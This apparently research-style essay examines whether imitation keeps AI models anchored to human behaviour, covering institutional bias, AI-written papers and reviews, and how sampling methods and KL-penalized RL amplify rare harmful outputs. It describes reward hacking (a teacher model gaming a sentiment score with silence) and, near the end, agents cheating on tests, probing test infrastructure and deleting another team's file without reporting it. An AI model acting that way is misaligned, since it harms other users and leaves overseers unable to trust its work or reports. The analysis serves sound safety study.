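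The theorem doesn't cover language models trained in the ordinary way. Such a model has one set of parameters instead of a list of rival models, and nothing in its training makes it hand control to a person when plausible models of that person disagree. Adding RL creates a further problem. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) argues that keeping an agent close to an ordinary predictor doesn't reliably restrain it.

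## What changes when an institution is imitated instead of a person?

The argument that imitation is safe rests on how individual people behave. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) predicts that an imitator will act mostly as its mentor would, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says imitation is safe because it aims to produce only "outputs from safe humans". If an AI imitates an institution instead, developers first have to ask whether the institution is safe, because a group can do things none of its members would do alone.

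### Each premise with an institution in it

Cohen and Hutter start from the premise that no human has ever controlled all of humanity. No institution has either, but some have come closer than any individual could alone. Around 1920, the British Empire governed nearly a quarter of the world's people. A few states later built enough nuclear weapons to kill a large part of humanity. Defence ministries plan wars, so a model that accurately imitated one would sometimes plan wars too.

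Part of the same premise is that very few people would accept human extinction. People care about their families, but in an institution that care only helps if someone who can change a decision also sees its consequences. In China's famine of 1959 to 1961, local officials reported harvests much larger than the real ones, and the state took grain from the villages based on those reports. Estimates of the deaths range from about 15 million to more than 40 million. Probably few of the officials wanted anyone to starve, but each had a reason to report a large harvest. A model trained on their reports would have learned to write similarly inflated ones.

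Cohen and Hutter's second premise is that an imitator that let humanity die out would be imitating very poorly. This still holds for institutions, since none has let humanity die out. But states have caused wars and famines, so a model that helped to cause one could be imitating a state quite well. Knowing that a model imitates an institution therefore rules out much less harm, though how much less depends on the institution. The worst conduct of an encyclopedia's editors is fairly mild, and a developer could choose to imitate only groups like that.

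The third premise, that a highly advanced imitator will imitate well, is also weaker. There are billions of people to learn from but only about 200 states, and a state rarely makes a decision as large as going to war. Asking for help also becomes slow. The cautious imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated asked its demonstrator about 487 questions. A committee that met monthly and settled ten questions each time would need about four years to answer them. Developers might be tempted to ask one member instead, but they would then lose the committee's checks.

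### Restraints that come from other people

Institutions also face restraints that single people do not. A commenter on the AI Impacts page compares states to large computers regulated by laws, whose constitutions are supposed to guarantee their friendliness but often fail. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) list some of the restraints that people have built over time: editors, peer review and libel laws for print, and election law, deposit insurance and stock market regulation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission for markets, democracies and bureaucracies. The economist Amartya Sen argued that no substantial famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a fairly free press, because newspapers report hunger and voters punish governments for it.

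Most of these restraints are actions by people outside the group a model would imitate. Whether the model learns anything from the restraints depends largely on when those people act.

Suppose a company's clerks prepare payments, and 1 in 100 is fraudulent. A second employee has to approve each payment and stops 90 percent of the frauds, so about 1 in 1,000 of the payments that go out is fraudulent. A model that imitates completed payments learns this lower rate, so it benefits from the check even though its training data doesn't show the check. A model that imitates the clerks' drafts learns the higher rate and still needs someone to approve its work. In this case, it's safer to learn from the completed payments.

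However, the model has learned only which payments the check let through in the past. If new software makes a new kind of fraud possible, an alert employee may notice something odd and call the supplier. The completed payments don't record such calls, so the model has had no chance to learn when to make one.

Restraints that act after publication do even less to keep bad outputs out of the training data. A newspaper that prints a libel may lose in court a year later, but copies of the article can remain in archives and on other websites. The judgment is a separate document that the training data may not include. Editors who hear about the case become more careful because they could be sued next. A model can imitate their careful style, but it has nothing to lose in a lawsuit, although its developer may.

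Deposit insurance works without appearing in a bank's documents. Customers who know they will get their money back have no reason to rush to withdraw it. A model that learned banking from insured banks could pick up habits that are safe only while the insurance exists.

Sometimes an institution is restrained only by the number of people who have to cooperate. Suppose an illegal order has to pass through ten officials, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is about 40 percent. If one model does all ten jobs and decides once whether to refuse, the chance falls to 5 percent, even if it imitates each official perfectly. A model trained only on orders that officials carried out would have no examples of refusal, and might never refuse.

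A model trained on an institution's outputs can reproduce the effects of some of the institution's past restraints in familiar situations. Training doesn't provide people to stop the model in new situations, so whoever uses it has to.

### Many ways to produce the same paper

The payments example compares two kinds of training data, artefacts and conduct. An artefact is something a group leaves behind, such as a payment or a printed paper. Conduct is what the group's members did to produce it. Safety is mostly about conduct, which institutions publish less often than artefacts.

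Many kinds of conduct can lead to the same artefact. If a group might follow any of several procedures, the probability of a particular paper is

P(paper) = Σ P(procedure) × P(paper | procedure)

where the sum covers all the procedures. Training on papers fits only the total. Two models with the same total have the same loss, even if one follows honest procedures and the other does not.

For example, one psychologist can test a single hypothesis and report that the result passed the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, while another tests twenty and reports only the one that passed. If none of the twenty effects is real and the tests are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass. The two papers could be identical word for word. Training on such papers would therefore not teach a model to prefer the first procedure, though other text in its training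 data might.

A clinical trial takes a large team several years, but a language model that has to write the paper in one go cannot recruit patients, so it can only fill the results section by making up numbers. The better it imitates real papers, the more plausible the numbers will be. This succeeds as an imitation of a text, but it would be fraud if a human author did it.

Scientists already use language models to write or edit many results sections. Dmitry Kobak, who helped measure how many, worries about this because the models can invent data, according to *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese news report. Most of these scientists presumably have real data and only want help describing it, but a reader can't confirm that from the paper.

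The sociologist Philip Cohen describes a related problem in *Where should SocArXiv draw the AI line?*, a post for the social science preprint server SocArXiv. The server received a paper it would have accepted a few years earlier. The paper was boring and superficial, but it had complex statistical models, apparently done competently. Such a paper used to be fairly good evidence that its author had spent a long time on the subject. Now that an AI model can produce the same paper without that effort, moderators need another way to find out whether the author did the work.

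Developers could instead train a model on conduct, as in the 2019 proposal to record people at work. A recording of a clinical trial would include the months of waiting and the phone calls to patients who missed appointments. Few institutions have such recordings, and fewer would share them. Even then, the model would have to be able to wait and actually do so. Institutions are safe partly because they are slow. For example, a parliament debates a bill several times so that opponents can read it and object, which they couldn't do if a model drafted and enacted a rule in a minute.

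### Mistakes that institutions pass on

Journals are more likely to publish a study if it finds an effect (publication bias). *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) measured this bias by comparing journals with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs for sale. The FDA had 74 trials on file and judged 38 of them, or 51 percent, to be positive. Journals published 37 of those 38. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were not published in journals, 11 were published in a way that made the result look positive, and 3 were published as negative. Someone who read only the journals would have found 48 of 51 trials that looked positive, or 94 percent.

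A model that accurately imitated these articles would assign a positive result a probability of 94 percent. Sampling at low temperature lets a model outperform its demonstrators when their errors are random, but here it would strengthen the bias toward positive results. At a temperature of 0.5, the model would report a positive result 99.6 percent of the time. If it had learned from the FDA's files instead, the same temperature would raise the rate only from 51 to 52 percent.

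Many published findings also fail when someone repeats the study. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports replications of 100 psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97 percent had statistically significant results, but only 36 percent of the replications did, and the average effect in the replications was about half as large. Some of the replications may have missed real effects, but a model that treated the original results as accurate would still predict effects that are much too large.

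Prestige is a third source of error, since a journal's tier is only a proxy for the quality of the ideas it publishes. Gong and colleagues cite research in which neither seniority nor editorial experience made reviewers more consistent, so a developer can't fix tier labels just by asking more senior people. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) cites earlier work in which AI reviewers had learned from human data to favour authors for their institution, seniority or fame.

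Institutions can also overlook the same thing for years. As Farrell and colleagues describe it, central banks before 2008 reduced the financial economy to a few key variables. The economy looked stable while problems grew in the housing market, which the banks paid little attention to. A model that imitated their reports would probably have ignored housing too. More models trained on the same reports wouldn't help, because they would share the error.

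Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, found that some language models add to these errors. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. The odds of an overly broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. The models were chatbots from early 2025 or before. Their overgeneralisations could come as much from being trained to be helpful as from the literature they had learned from.

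There is also evidence that models can predict results that journals have not printed. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects, and 0.90 for unpublished experiments, which it could not have read about. So the model had learned something about how people behave beyond what journals report. But a correlation stays the same if a model exaggerates every effect by the same factor, which is the error we would expect from publication bias.

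Researchers could use the FDA's files for a better test by having a base model predict the results of registered trials that were never published. If it predicted that nearly all of them succeeded, it would have learned the journals' bias. If it predicted that about half succeeded, it would have corrected for that bias, perhaps because its training data also includes criticism of the journals.

### How much of the record do people still write?

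The errors above come from people, but AI now contributes to much of the scientific literature. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimated the share from words that became much more common after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If a fraction p of papers would normally contain a certain word, and a fraction q now do, then

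share of papers with AI assistance ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p)

For example, if the trend from 2018 to 2022 had continued, 33 percent of abstracts in December 2025 would have contained the word "these", but 50 percent did. Even if every AI-assisted abstract contained it, at least 0.17/0.67, or 25 percent, of the abstracts must have had AI assistance. The team then used large sets of words, chosen so that nearly every AI-assisted abstract would contain at least one. This brings the lower limit close to the true share.

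They applied the method to about 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers. By December 2025, 89 percent had signs of AI-assisted writing or editing. Only about 40 percent of random 255-word passages did, so people still wrote much of the text without AI. Among these passages, AI assistance was about twice as common in discussion sections (68 percent) as in methods sections (32 percent). Over all of 2025, it was much more common in papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers (72 percent) than in papers from English-speaking countries (37 percent).

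These figures include papers that AI only lightly polished. Andrew Gray of University College London points out in Wang's report that current tools can't distinguish a paper that AI wrote from one whose grammar it corrected. The estimate could also be too high if people have started using words that the models use often in their own writing, or too low if people avoid those words.

AI also writes some of the reviews. In *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, Shen and Wang (2026) trained a detector on real reviews from 2021 and AI-generated imitations of them, then applied it to later reviews from the journal Nature Communications and from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference.

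| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers with signs of AI writing or editing | 19% | 52% | 77% |
| ICLR reviews classed as AI-generated | 0% | 7.3% | 20.0% |
| Nature Communications reviews classed as AI-generated | 0.3% | 1.7% | 12.3% |

The near-zero figures for 2023 suggest that the detector rarely mistakes human reviews for AI. But detectors differ on how much of a review AI wrote. Among reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers, *Sem-Detect* (2026) classed 5 percent as fully AI-generated and 61 percent as refined by AI, while another detector classed 24 percent as fully generated and 32 percent as refined. Both classed more than half of the reviews as either generated or refined by AI.

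The number of papers is growing quickly too. Monthly submissions to arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, roughly doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris says in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) that AI tools are helping to drive the increase. According to *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026), the number of mathematics preprints in 2026 is 36.8 percent above the pre-2022 trend, with more authors submitting and more of them submitting repeatedly. Authors are also more open about using AI. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the share of mathematics preprints disclosing substantive use rose from about 1 percent in March 2026 to 14 percent in August.

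On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris explains that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could produce papers, and calls the new rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the rule by having different co-authors submit their papers. Avasthi (2026) objects that the rule ties the amount of science on the server to volunteer moderators' time, even though people using AI can now do real research much faster.

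### Fewer independent answers and a weaker anchor

Different people's errors can cancel out, but text from one model, or from several similar ones, may repeat the same error thousands of times.

Take the earlier example of a question with four possible answers, where people choose the right one 40 percent of the time and each wrong one 20 percent. Now suppose that a share a of the papers take their answer from one AI model, which always gives the same wrong answer. That answer becomes the most common when

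0.2 × (1 − a) + a > 0.4 × (1 − a)

which is true once a exceeds one sixth, or about 17 percent. The people are as good as before, but the next imitator is always wrong. The measured shares of AI-assisted papers are far above 17 percent, but this calculation only counts papers where the AI supplied the answer. Polishing the grammar of a correct conclusion does no harm of this kind.

AI reviews resemble each other more than human reviews do. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, compared all 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026 and found only a small difference in similarity between fully AI-generated reviews and the rest. The difference was larger when they had AI systems review 60 of the papers. Claude's reviews used the phrase "how does the method handle" for 21.7 percent of the papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's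 own reviews appeared for fewer than 1 percent.

The AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. If all of their agreement came from shared errors, adding more AI reviewers could reduce the typical error by at most 30 percent. Some of the agreement probably reflects real differences in quality. But human scores better predicted which papers the conference accepted, partly because the people who decide rely on human reviews.

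Papers may also be converging. Baumann and colleagues asked a model to rewrite papers and found that the new versions were 6.5 percent more similar to each other than the originals. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a study of 41 million papers in which AI use was associated with more publications and citations but a narrower range of topics. AI may not be the cause, since researchers who work on popular topics may be more likely to adopt it.

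Work can improve on average even as it becomes less diverse. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) examined 69,209 papers in health informatics and concluded that AI-assisted writing is not simply a sign of lower quality. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that the AAAI-26 conference gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review, and that authors and committee members preferred these to human reviews on technical accuracy and research suggestions. King and Worthington compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts, which editors and authors had judged unusually good, and found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. The earlier comparisons they cite had mixed results. At one medical journal, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did, while editors at another preferred the AI reviews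 on five of seven criteria.

A review written with AI can be better than one written without it and still be a worse anchor to human behavior. A model that learns from text other models wrote no longer imitates only people, so we can't assume it won't do something just because no human would. Some of that text comes from models trained with RL, so a habit that RL produced can spread through imitation to models that had no RL. Kobak warns in Wang's report that any bias in the models will seep into the whole scientific literature. Restricting the training data to peer-reviewed papers doesn't solve this, because people now use AI to help write both the papers and the reviews.

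Human checking has become less certain but has not disappeared. At ICLR 2026, 8,015 of the 19,490 papers had at least one human review and at least one AI review, according to Baumann and colleagues. Developers could also use only text from before ChatGPT, almost all of which was written by people. But the model would then miss everything people have learned since, and that gap grows every year.

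### Can we govern models as we govern markets?

Farrell and colleagues see language models as cultural and social technologies, and think it is a mistake to see them as intelligent agents. In their view, the models let people use what other people know, as print, markets and bureaucracies do. A price summarises the costs and wishes of millions of people, so a buyer doesn't need to understand how the product is made. Similarly, a model summarises an enormous body of text, so someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly getting help from thousands of earlier applicants.

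On this view, it matters less whether a model has learned an institution's restraints. People built regulators to restrain stock markets rather than expecting the markets to restrain themselves. They could do the same with AI, but Farrell and colleagues stress that the earlier restraints took sustained effort and constant revision. In the payments example, whoever replaces the clerks with a model can likewise keep the employee who approves the payments.

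Models can still do harm under this view. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology*, a follow-up from 2026, argues that markets and bureaucracies have no intentions but often seem "monstrous" to people harmed by their power. It adds that a statistical model trained to do well on average may do badly in rare situations, and may give no sign that it is in one. A welfare office that used such a model could treat most applicants well but fail the few with unusual circumstances. Losing their income would harm these people about as much as if someone had intended it.

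One weakness of the comparison is that models increasingly act. Farrell and colleagues wrote in 2025 that language models simply sample and generate text. Developers now sell agents that run programs, send messages and spend money, which a library or a price can't do. People have long governed institutions that act, such as companies, so the comparison may only need to shift from markets to companies. But a company's employees can refuse an order or report a crime, and replacing them with agents removes that restraint.

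Institutions can also respond too slowly. New York had a stock exchange for more than a century before the United States created the Securities and Exchange Commission in 1934, five years after the crash of 1929. AI is spreading much faster than that. Scientific institutions have reacted within a few years, but their new rules are hard to enforce. ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, randomly assigned some reviewers to a ban on AI and others to a policy that allowed limited use. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that, among reviewers who answered a survey, 22.5 percent of those under the ban admitted using AI anyway, and 36.5 percent of the others admitted using it in ways their policy prohibited. Which policy reviewers were assigned made almost no difference to which papers the conference accepted. That may mean that limited use of AI is harmless,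 or that the two groups behaved too similarly to tell.

Outside restraints also have to be independent of what they restrain. If authors, reviewers and regulators all rely on the same few models, they may all miss the same mistake. The FDA could detect the journals' bias because it had the results of trials that the journals never printed. An AI regulator would similarly need records such as complete logs of what a model did while producing a report, as well as people or separately built tools to check them.

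## How far can a model be pushed past its data and stay human-anchored?

A model that only imitates does rare things about as rarely as its demonstrators do. Developers who want better answers have to make some outputs more likely than imitation would, whether by lowering the temperature, picking the best of several answers or using RL. For each of these methods, we can calculate how much more likely a harmful output could become.

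Suppose an assistant that learned bookkeeping from human accountants has a one-in-a-million chance of deleting a ledger to hide an error.

### Choosing between complete answers

In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n complete answers, a person or program scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. If each answer has a chance p of deleting the ledger, the chance that at least one of them does is

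1 − (1 − p)^n ≤ n × p

The scorer can only pick an answer that the model wrote, so this method can make any outcome at most n times as likely. With n = 100, the chance of a deletion is at most 1 in 10,000. It gets that high only if the scorer ranks the deletion above every other answer, perhaps because the deletion makes the books balance.

The gain in skill can be large. If the model solves a problem in 5 percent of its attempts, and the scorer always identifies a correct solution, the best of 100 attempts is correct 99.4 percent of the time. But the limit applies to good outcomes too. If the model writes a particular proof once in a billion attempts, picking the best of 100 attempts will produce that proof at most once in ten million selections.

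Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a related method called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that it starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by how useful they are expected to be, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random. The actions it keeps become 1/q times as likely as before, and the rest become impossible, so

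chance with the quantilizer ≤ p / q

A quantilizer that keeps the top 1 percent would delete the ledger at most once in 10,000 tries, the same upper bound as choosing the best of 100. MIRI adds that no other method with the same limit on expected harm does better.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to a large heap of apples, one of them rotten. A random pick is very likely safe, but someone who searches as hard as possible for the highest-scoring apple may end up choosing only among bad ones. It also asks where the trusted distribution would come from.

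Institutions are one possible source, and journals already work a little like quantilizers. If a journal accepts the best tenth of its submissions, fabricated papers can be at most ten times as common in print as among submissions. So if 1 in 1,000 submissions is fabricated, at most 1 in 100 published papers is. A developer who trains a model on those papers and keeps the top tenth of its outputs could raise the share to 1 in 10. That last figure assumes that fabricated papers look better than honest ones at both stages, which is plausible because people who invent their results can make them as impressive as they like.

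According to *When to use quantilization*, the method is best when some actions are both fairly common and much better than what people usually do. Without such actions, plain imitation is better. Much professional work probably includes them, since the best tenth of legal briefs are much better than average and not very rare, but scientific breakthroughs are too rare to qualify.

A critic in an online forum for alignment researchers calls quantilizers a failure, arguing that a quantilizer is about as powerful as a perfect optimiser that has to describe its plan in log₂(1/q) bits. That is under 7 bits when q is 1 percent, and about 20 when q is one in a million. If developers make q small enough for the quantilizer to find remarkable plans, they also allow enough bits to describe a dangerous one.

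### Choosing at every step

MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that increases in probability multiply across decisions. If an agent makes 20 decisions and keeps the top half of its options each time, the probability of a particular sequence of actions can double 20 times, making it about a million times more likely.

The same thing can happen at low temperature, which raises skill by removing scattered mistakes. A model that always takes the most popular option multiplies the probability of its sequence by 1/p at each step, where p is that option's original probability. Suppose a large payment calls for 20 checks, and half of the clerks skip each one, a quarter phone the supplier and a quarter send an email. If they decide independently at each check, about one payment in a million goes out with no checks at all, whereas a model that always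 takes their most popular option skips every check on every payment.

This is a worst case, because the harmful option has to be the most common choice at every step. If deleting the ledger requires one choice that few accountants would make, the cooled model never deletes it. Skipping checks was tolerable among the clerks only because they rarely all skipped them on the same payment.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

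RL on its own puts no limit on how much likelier an answer can become, so many developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the base model:

objective = average reward − β × KL(model ‖ base)

KL(model ‖ base) = Σ model(y) × log[model(y) / base(y)]

The sum covers every possible answer y. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as they separate. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The developers choose β, and the model that scores best on this objective is

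model(y) = base(y) × e^(reward(y) / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer that the base model considers impossible stays impossible. Everything else depends on β.

Suppose deleting the ledger earns a reward of 1, because the books then balance, and everything else earns 0.5. With β at 0.1, the one-in-a-million chance of a deletion rises to about 1 in 6,700. With β at 0.05 it rises to 2.2 percent, and at 0.03 to about 95 percent. A fairly small change in β can therefore take a model from almost never doing something to nearly always doing it.

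Developers can also set a fixed limit on the KL divergence instead of penalizing it. The table shows the highest probability the deletion could reach under each method.

| Method | Highest possible chance of a one-in-a-million event |
|---|---|
| Best of 100 answers | 0.01% |
| Quantilizer, top 1 percent | 0.01% |
| KL limit of 4.6 nats | 38% |
| KL limit of 10 nats | 76% |
| Most popular option at each of 20 steps (p = 0.5) | 100% |

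The third row has the same KL as the quantilizer in the second, 4.6 nats. The quantilizer limits the increase in probability for every outcome, but KL is an average of log ratios across outcomes. Raising the probability that the model deletes the ledger from one in a million to 38 percent gives a log ratio of nearly 13 nats, but that ratio has only 38 percent of the weight in the average. A KL limit can therefore be tight on average and still allow an extreme change in the probability of one outcome.

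### When the anchor is only an imitation

These calculations all start from the base model, but people trust the human it imitates. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues argue that staying close to an imitator does not guarantee staying close to the person.

Suppose an accountant would never delete a ledger, but the imitator gives deletion a probability of 1 in 10,000, because no finite amount of data can rule it out. The imitator is very accurate by the usual measure, and a model that copied it exactly would have zero KL divergence from it. But that model's KL divergence from the accountant would be infinite, because the model would sometimes delete a ledger.

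RL makes this worse because it looks for such gaps. The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every possible program as an explanation of the human data and gives shorter programs more weight. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the human well. Another program makes the same predictions until some new event happens, such as the company's first order from Greenland, and from then on predicts whatever earns the most reward.
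2. Until that event, both programs have predicted everything equally well, so no amount of data can favour one over the other.
3. The second program is longer, but only by the few instructions needed to describe the event, the reward and a search for the best actions. If these take 20 bits, it keeps about a millionth of the first program's weight.
4. An RL agent that waits for the event can then follow the reward-seeking predictions. Its total KL from the imitator is at most about 20 bits, or 14 nats, however long it continues.

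Cohen and Hutter defended imitation by arguing that always acting like a human is simpler than making exceptions. That may be right, but the model still assigns the exceptions a small probability. This is harmless when the model only samples from its predictions, but an optimiser can amplify it.

More data helps very little. It makes simple new events rarer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that, as data accumulates, the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

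KL is still better than some alternatives, such as total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any set of outcomes. If developers limit that distance instead, only the actions that maximise reward become more likely, even when the base model is a perfect copy of the human.

### The teacher that stopped talking

The theorem covers an ideal imitator that nobody can build, so Cohen and colleagues tested whether anything similar happens with a real one. They used Mixtral, an openly available base model, to write both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student, then used RL to change only the teacher's lines. A small program rated the sentiment of the student's replies from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more positive replies, and this rating was the reward. Each conversation stopped at 256 tokens.

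The team first tried the standard fixed penalty but could not find a good setting. A small penalty had too little effect once the teacher found a high-reward strategy, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the teacher from learning at all. They therefore built a network that could not exceed a total KL budget per conversation, and tried budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

The trained teachers mostly learned to give empty replies. When the teacher is silent, the student tends to be silent too, and the program gives an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5, apparently higher than conversation scored. Starting the silence used much of the budget, but continuing it used almost none, because a base model predicts another blank line after several in a row. With a 20-nat budget, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fit more empty replies into the limit.

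Another language model, GPT-3.5, compared the transcripts and chose the untrained teacher over the 10-nat teacher in 84.7 percent of pairs, and over the 20-nat teacher in 88.7 percent. A budget of 10 nats is enough to turn a 1 in 22,026 chance into a certainty. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who stays silent after a student says "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the trained teacher was further from people than from the base model.

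That comparison is a guess about the training data, which may contain many broken transcripts with missing lines. The result from longer conversations matters more for developers. With the same total KL budget, the KL per token was lower than in shorter conversations, but the silences were just as frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. A low average KL per token is therefore no evidence that a model still behaves like its base model.

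Cohen and colleagues call the outcome bad but not catastrophic, and acknowledge that it confirms only part of the theory. The theorem assumes that the behaviour is simple because it maximises reward, but silence was simple for another reason.

### A stricter anchor, and what it would cost

They propose to fix this by replacing the base model with the cautious imitator from earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. This imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator gives it. Suppose two plausible models of the accountant give deleting a ledger zero probability and a third gives it 1 percent. An ordinary imitator averages them and gives the deletion a probability slightly above zero, which RL can amplify. The cautious imitator gives it zero, and RL with a finite KL limit can't raise that.

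If the true model is among the plausible ones, the cautious imitator gives each action a probability no higher than the accountant does. Replacing the imitator's probability with the accountant's therefore cannot increase the ratio inside the KL divergence's logarithm. So any model within a given KL budget of the cautious imitator is also within that budget of the accountant.

The paper sums this up as moving from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do". Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a large language model, and the system would sometimes have to stop and ask a person. Cohen and colleagues also expect the restriction to limit the system's capabilities, and they describe the result as "decently-superhuman".

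Readers in the online forum thought the drawback might be greater than that. One wrote that the plan seems to work until you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. A second reader defended the plan, arguing that a system that can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate from past normal behaviour too. The reply was that rewards can be extrapolated further, since people would happily reward an AI for curing malaria even if the cure involved steps no person would think of taking.

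That objection seems right about capability. An anchor works by making unfamiliar actions unlikely, whether they would lead to a cure or a disaster. But although rewards extend easily to new situations, they can be wrong there, as when the sentiment program extrapolated and gave silence a neutral score.

Another reader compared the silent teacher to the slightly altered photographs that fool image classifiers, and suggested checking outputs at several scales. Each blank line looks normal after the previous one, but a summary saying that the teacher never spoke would look very strange. The same reader noted that a penalty for diverging from the real human's behaviour would do this automatically, if anyone could compute it. Someone else in the discussion pointed out that normal behaviour isn't always safe.

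### Strong play that still looks human

Board games supply the best evidence that a model can get stronger without leaving human behaviour behind. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, trained networks to imitate human players and then let them look ahead, with a penalty for moving away from the imitation. The resulting policy has the same form as the one above:

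chance of a move ∝ human chance × e^(expected value / λ)

Suppose people play move A 90 percent of the time and move B 10 percent, and search finds that B's expected value is higher by 0.1. With λ at 0.1, the program plays B 23 percent of the time. With λ at 0.02, it plays B 94 percent of the time. If people never play a move, the program never plays it either, whatever the value of λ.

In chess and Go, this search made the programs stronger than imitation alone and also better at predicting what people would play. Human players look ahead too, so a network that picks moves without looking ahead misses some of the moves they find. In Diplomacy, a strategy game in which seven players move at the same time and need one another's cooperation, the search was much stronger than imitation and predicted human moves about equally well.

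Diplomacy also shows why staying close to human play can be an advantage. An earlier program that learned only by playing against itself developed a style incompatible with programs trained on human games. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) then combined RL with a penalty for departing from human play in an agent called Diplodocus. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human players, its two versions ranked first and third. Cicero, a Meta system from the same year that negotiated in writing, more than doubled the average human score over 40 online games.

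On this evidence, a model can beat nearly all the individuals it learned from and stay anchored in the first sense, meaning it is unlikely to do what people would almost never do. But a game's rules define winning exactly, so there is no flawed reward to exploit, and they specify every legal move. Accounting software has neither advantage. People also break promises in Diplomacy, so a program that stays close to human play may well betray its allies.

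### How often do current models cheat?

Frontier developers rely heavily on RL and have reasons not to restrict it much. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that making agents optimise less strongly, as quantilizers do, would probably reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. It is more favourable to limiting how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning, and cites an experiment in which this prevented language-model agents from cheating in ways that take several steps.

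*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL for language models, says that a model trained with RL is no longer limited by the demonstrator but is "bounded by what the reward can recognize as good". In the guide's own runs, though, RL mostly made the model more reliable at what the base model could already do. The share of problems solved on the first attempt rose by about two points, while the share solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. Frontier training runs are much larger, so their models may have moved further from their base models.

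When training rewards the wrong thing, models learn to cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The table combines the tracker's figures with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

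| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The wide differences between these rates, three of which come from one company, suggest that heavy RL doesn't determine how much a model cheats. Better rewards and other training can evidently reduce cheating a great deal. But a low rate in these scenarios is weaker evidence about tasks where cheating is harder to detect.

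Telling models not to cheat helps only partly. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 frontier models on 23 cybersecurity puzzles. Without a warning, 37.1 percent of the apparent successes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online, and only one model never cheated. The strictest instructions reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Four models cheated more after a warning, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure.

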